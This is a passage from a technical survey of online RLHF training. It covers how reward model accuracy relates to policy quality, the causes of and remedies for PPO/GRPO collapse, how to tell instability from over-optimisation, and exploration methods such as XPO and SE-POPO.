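A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. In one of their experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7 to 89.2, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 for the policy trained with the untrained judge. Rewarding the judge for sound explanations as well gave about the same accuracy, 89.8, and a better policy, which averaged 59.7. All three policies improved on the starting score of 53.9.

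Accuracy and policy quality sometimes rise together. Liu and colleagues raised their reward model's accuracy from 89.0% to 92.4% by having it estimate the importance of separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. PPO with the new model did better on nine of ten measures across two policies. The exception was the length-corrected AlpacaEval score for Qwen3-8B, which fell from 55.3 to 52.0. The new method may also have changed other properties of the reward model's scores, including their spread.

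Larger reward models can also help in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best Arena-Hard results after a correction for style. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. A higher RewardBench score generally predicted a better policy, but not always, and the reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

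### What to measure before training online

The most useful accuracy test uses pairs of responses sampled from the policy on the prompts planned for training, with labels from people or another trusted source. The test needn't be large. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is barely small enough to distinguish it from 59% and too large to distinguish it from 64%. Breaking the results down by prompt type may show that the reward model is reliable on chat but close to chance on code.

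A developer can use the same samples to check how much the scores vary, by scoring about eight responses to each prompt and counting the prompts whose responses all get nearly the same score. If the judge's scores are partly random, scoring each response twice is worthwhile. When two scores for the same response differ as much as scores for different responses, dividing by the group's spread will mostly amplify noise.

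Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the model itself, so that the reward model matches the policy. That means training a new reward model from the policy's own line of checkpoints, on preference data with prompts similar to those in the online run.

Even the better accuracy measures predict the outcome only weakly, so a short trial run is still worthwhile. The trial has to track a measure of quality other than the training reward, which rose in both of Lai and colleagues' runs. A trial that stops too early can also favour the wrong reward model, because widely spread scores produce fast early gains, whether or not they last.

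## How the policy update becomes unstable and what that does to the gain

An online run can end with a worse policy than it started with, even when the reward model is accurate. Each update changes the samples the policy generates next, so a faulty update also worsens the data for later updates. A run can therefore quickly lose gains that took hundreds of steps to make.

### One update, step by step

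PPO and GRPO both use the scores of a batch of responses to compute an advantage for each token, which is positive if the outcome was better than the baseline. A PPO run typically repeats this step hundreds of times, according to *OPPO* (2025).

Generating text is slow, so developers usually take several optimiser steps on each batch. Four is a common number for GRPO, according to Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* After the first of these steps, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance ratio, which divides a token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one:

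$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. If the new policy would write a token twice as often as the old one did, each sample of it counts double. Both algorithms also clip the ratio. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

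With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping does not limit the update when the ratio moves the other way. If a token with a negative advantage has become five times as likely as it was under the old policy, it gets five times the downward push it would get at a ratio of 1. The direction is right, but a handful of such tokens can dominate the step.

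### Noisy advantages

A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that this score affects the advantage of every token, so the advantages within a response often share the same sign. If a 500-token answer contains one false claim and scores below average, GRPO lowers the probability of all 500 tokens. Over many samples, the good tokens will also appear in high-scoring answers and their probabilities will recover, but until then the updates are noisy.

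A good value model can reduce this noise. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.8 up to the false claim and 0.2 after it. PPO can then assign most of the penalty to the tokens where the prediction fell. A value model that predicts 0.5 throughout doesn't help PPO locate the false claim, and one that wrongly predicts which passages will lead to high reward adds new errors.

Learned reward models can also produce extreme scores, because Bradley-Terry training puts no limit on them. *Nemotron-Cascade* warns that a few such scores can make training unstable. Suppose eight responses score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 20, and the 20 is a mistake. GRPO subtracts the mean of 2.9 and divides by the standard deviation of 6.5. The responses that scored 1 get an advantage of −0.29, so the update makes them less likely, although each scored higher than four of the other seven. If the developer caps scores at 2,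 the advantage of these responses is +0.54.

### When a few samples dominate

PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token, which only approximates the exact correction for a response, the product of all its token ratios. Small differences compound in that product, so if the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the error from using token ratios is at most proportional to $e^D-1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios along the response. For 1,000 tokens, that factor is about 1.7 when every ratio is off by 0.1%, and about 21,000 when every ratio is off by 1%.

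Using the exact weights removes this bias but can make the update very noisy, since one response may outweigh all the others. The effective sample size measures how bad this is. For a batch of $B$ responses with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is $B$. If one of eight samples has a weight of 8 and the other seven have 0.5, the weights add up to 11.5 and their squares to 65.75, so the effective sample size is $11.5^2/65.75$, or about 2. The update then uses eight responses but is about as noisy as an average over two.

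### Stale samples

Long responses take much longer to generate than short ones, so a system that waits for every response leaves many GPUs idle. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by generating and training at the same time, so the samples lag a few updates behind the policy.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with samples up to ten updates old. They weighted whole responses and capped the weights at 8, which had delayed collapse longest among the clipping and masking methods they tried, but the run still collapsed. The effective sample size, as a share of the batch, first declined and then fell sharply. The KL divergence between the sampling policy and the trained policy then jumped, and the training reward and validation accuracy dropped. The same happened on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

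This order suggests, but doesn't prove, that updates dominated by a few responses caused the collapse. The effective sample size falls whenever the two policies move apart, so it may just be a more sensitive measure of the movement that shows up later in the KL divergence. Either way, it gives a useful early warning.

Longer lags make training less stable. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO stayed stable without lag but collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with a lag of 16, and step 130 with a lag of 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compares lags of 1 and 8 with the same model, data, reward and optimiser, and training collapsed with the lag of 8.

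The number of updates alone doesn't determine how far the policy has moved, because the size of each update matters too. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on maths problems. These are their results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Updates between refreshes of the sampler | Highest stable learning rate tested | Lowest learning rate that collapsed |
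|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000005 |
| 16 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000002 |
| 32 | 0.00000008 | 0.0000001 |

The product of the interval and the learning rate roughly separates the stable runs from the others, so doubling the interval requires roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

In the unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Whatever the interval, runs collapsed after 32 updates at the highest rate Song and colleagues tried and after 320 at a tenth of that rate. Lowering the learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a reward that has risen for 200 steps doesn't show that the run is stable. The exact agreement between intervals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Song and colleagues could only date a collapse to the nearest refresh. The result also conflicts with *GAC*, where longer lags brought earlier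 collapses.

Tian and colleagues took far more updates, 1,024 on each batch of samples. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the policy learned quickly and then collapsed.

The collapse was traced to responses with negative advantages. After many updates against the same bad response, some of its tokens become extremely unlikely, so the policy would almost never reach the text that follows them. GRPO uses only each token's own ratio, so it keeps training on that text at nearly full strength. Excluding the tokens after the extremely unlikely ones from training prevented the collapse, but excluding the unlikely tokens themselves did not.

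### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Samples can be off-policy even without any lag. Most systems generate text with a fast inference program such as vLLM and train with different software. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The two programs therefore give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights, a problem called training-inference mismatch.

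*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The first experiments made only one update per batch, so stale samples could not affect the results. With vLLM, the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved on maths until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

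GRPO had the same problem on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward held at about 0.93. With vLLM, when the trainer recomputed the old policy's probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and eventually fell to almost zero. When GRPO instead used the probabilities returned by vLLM, the reward dropped to about 0.4. In a separate check of the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage under vLLM, compared with none under VeXact.

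In the run with recomputed probabilities, the estimated KL divergence stayed flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. That estimate compares the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones, so it can't reflect differences between the trainer's probabilities and vLLM's.

These small differences do a lot of damage, even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text from entirely different models. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives a token a probability of 0.50, but the sampler produces it 52% of the time. Because the token appears more often than the trainer's probability implies and is always rewarded, the average update raises that probability towards 0.52. The system then copies the new weights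 to the sampler, which has the same bias and now produces the token about 54% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning has no such loop because its source of text stays fixed.

Subtracting the group's average reward shrinks this drift but doesn't remove it. Halfway through a response that is going well, the expected advantage is positive whatever the next token is, so the update still pulls the policy towards the sampler.

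The damage takes time to build up. Marek and Ryabinin trained the same 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with a sampler that stored numbers in 8 bits, and training was stable even without correction. They had to make the mismatch artificially severe to see differences between the remedies. The responses in their runs were short, while the VeXact runs on this model allowed more than 20,000 tokens, which may explain why ordinary vLLM was enough to cause a collapse there.

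Response length also matters. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the update can grow with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises the limit on the error ninefold. The average response length of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, and the 4B model's accuracy collapsed about 200 steps later.

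### Loss of diversity and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, so some loss of variety is expected. It becomes a problem when it removes alternatives the policy still needs. A group of eight samples has a 34% chance of including an approach that the policy takes 5% of the time, but only a 4% chance if the approach's probability falls to 0.5%. If all the responses become nearly identical, their scores do too, and GRPO has little to learn from.

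Researchers usually track variety by the policy's entropy. In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that instability and loss of variety are connected, because when a policy puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations, a small numerical difference can change an unlikely token's ratio a lot. Their method adds small learned noise inside the network during updates to keep the policy smoother. In maths training, it kept the entropy, gradients and KL divergence under control, while ordinary GRPO ended in spikes and a falling reward.

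The KL penalty slows the loss of variety, but a penalty that is too strong also prevents useful changes. The penalty doesn't fix stale samples, because it measures the distance to the reference policy, not to the policy that generated the samples. When Huang and colleagues added a small KL penalty to a run with a lag of 12, the run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

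### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-style clipping | Large policy changes on one batch | Numerical mismatch; wastes much of the signal in very old samples |
| Capping or discarding large importance weights | Part of the bias from off-policy samples | Some bias, and a threshold that needs tuning |
| Scaling the learning rate by effective sample size | Noisy steps dominated by a few responses | The cause of the uneven weights |
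| Score centring | Drift towards the sampler | Differences in which responses the sampler writes |
| A generation engine that matches the trainer | Numerical mismatch | Staleness; slower generation |
| Cutting the learning rate after responses lengthen | The build-up of noise and mismatch late in training | Slower learning after the cut |

In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO did not collapse when they refreshed the sampler only every 64 steps, but it did when they stored the sampler's numbers in 8 bits. The cause of a change in the ratio matters because clipping suits the gradual changes that come from training, not the less gradual ones that come from rounding errors.

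Their own remedy, score centring, computes how far the average update would pull the trainer towards the sampler at each point in the text, and subtracts that pull. It needs only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens and added less than 1% to the running time. Under their harshest rounding, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% accuracy on its training problems with score centring and 12% with capped weights, and every other method ended below 5%. With stale samples, score centring worked best combined with capped or masked weights.

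Capping weights on its own gives mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, capping each token's weight was the only correction of this kind that prevented collapse. But none of the caps Huang and colleagues tested reliably prevented collapse with a lag of 12 updates. That test ran on older GPUs that tend to increase numerical mismatch, so staleness may not be the only cause. Capping combined with a rule that discards badly mismatched responses brought vLLM training close to the VeXact result.

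Huang and colleagues instead reduce the learning rate whenever the weights become uneven:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ESS}/B}{\text{the same ratio without lag}}}$$

In the example with an effective sample size of 2 out of 8, the method halves the step, assuming the weights would be equal without lag. It also replaces the group average with a baseline that gives more weight to the responses that contribute most to the noise. Each change helped on its own, and together they kept training stable with samples up to 128 updates old. With a lag of 10, the method scored 71.6% on MATH-500, against 72.0% for training without lag, and used 93 GPU-hours instead of 134.

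A fixed low learning rate is simpler but slower. When Huang and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth of its normal value, the run became more stable but ended with lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues keep the normal rate until responses have lengthened, then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of that value. The first cut came at step 204 for the 4B model and step 160 for the 8B model. Both models then trained stably and reached a higher peak accuracy than before. The rule for timing the cuts comes from these two models, so it may not carry over to others.

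The VeXact results and those of Zhang and colleagues are compatible if collapse requires both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it. They seem to point to different causes because one set of experiments corrects the software and the other adjusts the learning rate.

Corrections can also reduce accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, Ye and colleagues measured an average of 66.2 for plain GRPO, 65.3 and 64.1 for two standard corrections, and 67.5 for their own method.

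### How implementation changed the verdict on PPO

PPO had a reputation for being hard to get right, and many academic results around 2023 favoured DPO. In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested how much PPO's settings contributed to both. They started from an ordinary implementation with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another.

The first was to normalise the advantages so that their scale stays the same from batch to batch. The second was to use a larger batch to average out noise, which halves when the number of independent samples quadruples. The third was to let the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy, which loosens the KL penalty as training goes on.

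The dialogue column below gives the average score from a reward model that was not used in training. APPS is a set of programming problems, and its columns give the percentage solved within five attempts. CodeContest has harder competition problems, and its columns give the percentage solved within 10 or 1,000 attempts. The dialogue policy was Llama 2 7B, and the programming policy was CodeLlama 34B.

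| Training | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest, 10 attempts | CodeContest, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

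On APPS, ordinary PPO more than halved the share of introductory problems that the model could solve. Iterative DPO scored 34.2 on the same problems, far above ordinary PPO, but PPO with all three changes scored ten points higher than DPO. Both versions of PPO got their reward from running the programs on test cases, so the difference between them came entirely from the update.

Ordinary PPO also seems to have lost diversity on CodeContest. It did better than the supervised model with 10 attempts but worse with 1,000, as one would expect if the policy kept repeating a few approaches. The three changes removed this loss.

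The settings mattered much less for dialogue, the only column that involves a learned reward model. Ordinary PPO already scored 0.706, ahead of 0.611 for offline DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO, and the three changes together added just 0.012. In comparisons with offline DPO, GPT-4 preferred the final PPO policy 42% of the time and DPO 30% of the time, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, the figures were 36% and 28%. On a separate safety dataset, PPO and iterative DPO both gave safe answers more than 99% of the time, but PPO's answers were more helpful.

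The moving reference needs some caution outside programming. It lets the policy move a long way from its starting point, which can be safe when test cases check the output but makes over-optimisation more likely with a learned reward model. For dialogue, the moving reference added only 0.002.

PPO's largest win is also the hardest to interpret, because the offline DPO training had evidently broken down. On another CodeContest measure, which allows ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none. The offline DPO policy had started to write meaningless code, so the result is weak evidence of how well a properly working DPO run would do. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy scored slightly below its supervised starting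 point.

### Evidence from learned reward models

Most of the evidence on collapse comes from training on maths problems, where a program checks the final answer. This makes the cause of collapse easier to find, because the reward stays accurate however much the policy changes. For the same reason, these experiments provide little evidence about RLHF with a learned reward model, whose scores contain errors.

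The chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to testing staleness with a learned reward model. In these experiments, DPO became unstable when they rarely refreshed the sampler. DPO uses no importance ratios, so uneven importance weights can't have caused this. The policy may have overfitted to old pairs, because it trained repeatedly on the same small prompt set between refreshes.

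In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training was more stable with a larger reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, early runs stayed stable for about 350 steps. A set of fixes, including limits on the range of the scores, extended this to 950 steps. Another fix changed how the loss averages over tokens, which kept responses from growing too long. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without the fixes, and leaving them out sometimes gave slightly better results.

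The better reward model may not fully explain why its runs were more stable, because the two sets of runs also used different policies. Even if it does, a larger reward model could help by giving fewer extreme scores or by being harder to exploit, and we can't tell which from the number of stable steps.

### Telling collapse from over-optimisation

Both failures make the policy worse, but they need different fixes. Retraining the reward model can stop it from overrating apologies, but a mismatch between two programs remains until the programs match. The training curves usually show which problem a run has.

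| Measurement | Over-optimisation | Unstable update |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Keeps rising | Falls, often suddenly |
| Independent measure of quality | Levels off or falls while the score rises | Falls at about the same time as the score |
| Effective sample size | Can stay normal | Often falls first |
| Size of the gradient | Can stay normal | Often spikes |
| KL divergence between sampler and trainer | Can stay small | Often spikes |
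| KL divergence from the reference policy | Usually grows steadily | May jump |

The first two rows matter most, and the other measurements are less reliable on their own. In the VeXact experiments, for instance, the reward fell long before the gradient spiked. Response length doesn't separate the two failures well, since a policy may produce longer answers to exploit the reward model, and longer answers also increase numerical mismatch.

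If the curves don't show whether instability or over-optimisation caused the decline, the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved before it, with fresh samples and a lower learning rate. If the update was unstable, the run should then last longer or stop failing. If the policy was over-optimising, the run should start to decline again at a similar distance from the reference policy, because the reward model still has the same errors. The repeat has to run long enough, since a lower learning rate may only postpone a collapse.

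The two failures can also occur together. An unstable update may push the policy into writing strange text that the reward model overrates. The score then recovers while the responses stay bad, and the problem can be detected only by reading them or using an independent judge.

### Why slightly stale samples are usually good enough

Semi-online training kept most of the gain in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, probably because a policy changes little in a few updates.

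The risk from stale samples also grows gradually. Song, Xu and colleagues proved that, while the policy stays close to the one that generated the samples, the resulting error is at most proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates since the last refresh. Each refresh resets this error to zero, so a short interval between refreshes saves most of the waiting time without letting the error grow large. Generating a batch ahead of time also lets the developer check it for extreme scores, endless loops or nearly identical responses before training on it.

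A safe interval between sampler refreshes for one model may be too long for another. At the learning rate of 0.000001 used in many of these experiments, the boundary for the Llama models would allow only one or two updates between refreshes. Tian and colleagues managed 1,024 updates between refreshes, or four refreshes in 4,096 updates, by discarding any response with a negative advantage once one of its tokens had become extremely unlikely. Their method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by about a third on average. All of these tests used maths problems. With a learned reward model, such long intervals would also give the policy more time to exploit an error before anyone sees the resulting responses.

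## Deliberate exploration and the labels it needs

Nobody can label a response until the policy has produced it. If the policy writes a particular response once in 10,000 tries, 64 samples for a prompt have about a 0.6% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 50% takes about 6,900 samples for the same prompt.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that passive exploration can be very slow. Its example has one prompt and two possible responses, and each round adds one labelled pair. When $\beta$ is below about 0.087, some reference policy makes the better response so rare that online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ lengthens the delay because it lets the optimal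 policy put most of its probability on responses that the reference policy almost never writes. All the samples in this example are on-policy, so using fresh samples doesn't prevent the delay.

### Optimism and XPO's extra term

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning theory is optimism, which means treating each option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. Suppose many comparisons put a familiar response's reward between 0.5 and 0.7, while a few comparisons put an unfamiliar one between −0.1 and 0.9. The familiar response has the higher best estimate, 0.6 against 0.4, but an optimistic learner tries the unfamiliar one because its upper bound is higher, 0.9 against 0.7. The learner either finds an improvement or collects labels that narrow the unfamiliar response's range, and then drops it.

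We can't work out such a range for every possible string of text. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, gets a similar effect from the formula behind DPO. Let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for a reward function $r$. As in the derivation of DPO, subtracting $\beta\log\big(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from the reward leaves $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response. Averaged over the responses of $\pi_r$, this difference is the RLHF objective, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value any policy could reach if $r$ were correct. Call it $V_r(x)$. An optimistic learner looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons well and also has a high $V_r$. Adding a constant to every reward would raise $V_r$ without changing any preference, so we subtract the average reward of the reference policy's responses:

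$$V_r(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference probabilities are fixed, so training can only raise this by lowering the average of $\log\pi_r$ over the reference policy's responses. XPO adds that average to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

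where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the exploration. In the theoretical version, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, so the extra term can reuse samples from the pairs.

XPO's extra term lowers the probability of typical responses. This helps the policy find good ones because, as Xu and colleagues pointed out, the DPO loss lets the policy shift probability to unlabelled responses without increasing the loss. If the reference policy almost always produces one of the labelled responses, cutting each of their probabilities to a tenth lowers the extra term by about $2.3\alpha$. XPO therefore moves probability to unlabelled responses, which are sampled in the next rounds and compared with the others. If people dislike one, the DPO loss pushes its probability back down. Offline, the same shift would be a failure because nobody would check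 the new responses.

Leaving out constants and some logarithms, XPO's shortfall from the best value after $T$ labelled pairs is at most

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can represent, and $V_{\max}/\beta$ limits how far any log-probability can move from the reference. $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage under the best possible distribution of responses, which need not be known. In the two-response example, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, because a distribution that picks each response half the time covers both, however rare one of them is under the reference policy.

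The guarantee requires that the network can represent the optimal policy, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. The last condition is the least realistic because the extra term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to be harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

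### Comparisons that are too easy

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is 7.4 when the reward range is 1, but about 22,000 when it is 5. It arises because Bradley-Terry labels carry little information when one response is much better than the other. Suppose two responses have rewards of 10 and 8, and we compare each with a poor response whose reward is 0. They win 99.995% and 99.97% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons each, we would expect 0.05 losses for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the labels would probably not show which is better. If we compare the two directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels are enough.

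Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, designed SE-POPO to avoid such one-sided comparisons. The current policy writes one response and a second policy, the sampler, writes the other. The sampler starts as the reference policy, and the improved policy replaces it after each block of training, so the sampler gets stronger as the policy does. Even with a poor sampler, a block of training can find a policy that is better than the sampler by a fixed amount, so about $R_{\max}$ blocks are enough.

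SE-POPO is also optimistic about something different, namely the chance of beating the sampler. Its practical version trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\Big)\right]$$

Like XPO, this makes the sampled responses less likely. But because the sigmoid flattens out, the effect weakens once a response is much less likely than under the reference policy, while XPO keeps lowering its log-probability with the same strength.

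The number of labels that SE-POPO needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range, so doubling the range multiplies the labels by 128. This growth is steep but no longer exponential. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features of the two responses, though Chen and colleagues also extend it to more general cases.

### A bonus that changes nothing

The next objection, raised in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, concerned the bonus itself. A common version of the theory uses $V_r$ as the bonus. The paper proves that, under the usual KL penalty, training a reward model with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. This is because of the constant from the XPO derivation. Adding the same number to every reward can make $V_r$ arbitrarily large without changing the preferences or the optimal policy.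 With some other divergences in place of KL, the bonus pulls the policy back towards responses that the reference policy already generates often.

This fault is more in the stated theory than in the trained models. XPO's actual loss does not have this fault, because subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes the free constant. The paper itself treats the losses used by XPO and SE-POPO as special cases of its General Exploratory Bonus (GEB).

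Under GEB's condition for optimism, the bonus must push a response's probability up more strongly the rarer that response was in past sampling. Many formulas meet this condition, and one of the simplest subtracts the average of $\pi(y\mid x)$, without a logarithm, over the reference policy's responses. In practice, the paper applies its bonuses only to rejected responses so that they don't lower the probability of the preferred ones.

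### Samplers that get stuck

A sound bonus can still fail if it leads to the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove this for two ways of choosing pairs. They measure regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over all rounds. When learning works, the shortfall in each round shrinks, so regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Linear regret means the shortfall in each round isn't shrinking.

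In their first example, the reference policy writes responses A, B and C equally often. A has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. VPO, a 2024 method by Cen and colleagues, draws both responses in a pair from the current policy and measures optimism relative to a fixed baseline policy, which here mostly writes A. The first pair has a 4 in 9 chance of not including A. If it doesn't, the labels contain no information about A, and the most optimistic reward function is one where A is worthless and B or C has the maximum reward, because that makes the possible gain over the baseline largest. The policy then almost stops writing A, so the next pair will probably leave it out too. If the maximum reward is 1 and $\beta=0.1$, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for 11,000 rounds, with the objective at least 0.5 below its best value throughout.

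In the second example, the learner draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, as XPO's theory prescribes. The reference policy nearly always produces a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Both beat the common response almost every time, so the learner can't determine which of the two is better. If the reference policy produces each of them once in 10,000 tries, this can continue for 10,000 rounds. The proven loss is only 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1/64. XPO's guarantee still holds because its factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 485 million, which allows for a very long wait.

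Li and Yan instead compare the current policy with the previous round's policy, updating the baseline every round. Their regret bound grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta=0.1$, and no longer depends exponentially on the reward range. But the proof treats every response separately, and the bound grows with at least the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it far too large to be useful for text. They ran no experiments on language models.

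Chen and colleagues tested the choice of sampler in iterative DPO. After three rounds, the policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting policy. According to their text, the average reward also differed substantially. The ablation table has the final average rewards reversed, but this looks like a misprint because their main results agree with the text.

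### Tracking what the labels already cover

XPO, SE-POPO and GEB all treat a response as unexplored if an earlier policy rarely wrote it. Other methods look at the labelled data directly. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a bonus based on $N(x,y)$, the number of times a response has appeared in the data:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

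With $\lambda=1$, the fraction is 1 for a new response, 0.5 for one seen three times and 0.1 for one seen 99 times. Bai and colleagues derive this fraction from the width of the uncertainty about a linear reward and prove that regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so a literal count would be zero for nearly everything. Bai and colleagues estimate the count with a small network that learns to predict coin flips. Each time a response enters the data, the method flips a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the result from the response's features. For a response seen once, the network can memorise the flip, so its squared output is 1. For one seen $N$ times, the best prediction is the average of the flips, which has an expected square of $1/N$. Similar responses have similar features, so a paraphrase of a familiar answer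 counts as partly familiar. Bai and colleagues report better instruction-following with Zephyr and Llama-3 models.

Nonsense is also absent from the dataset, and there is far more possible nonsense than good text. The KL penalty in the DPO loss has to keep the policy from generating it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure novelty for pairs of responses, since pairs are what people label. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the two responses' features inside the frozen starting model. The uncertainty about a pair is

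$$b=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_{s}\psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over past pairs. Suppose 99 past pairs differed by one unit in formality and none differed in humour. With $\lambda=\gamma=1$, the uncertainty about a new pair is 0.1 if it differs by one unit in formality and 1 if it differs by one unit in humour. DEPO adds $b$ to the predicted margin between the responses, so its bonus assumes the favourable end of the range.

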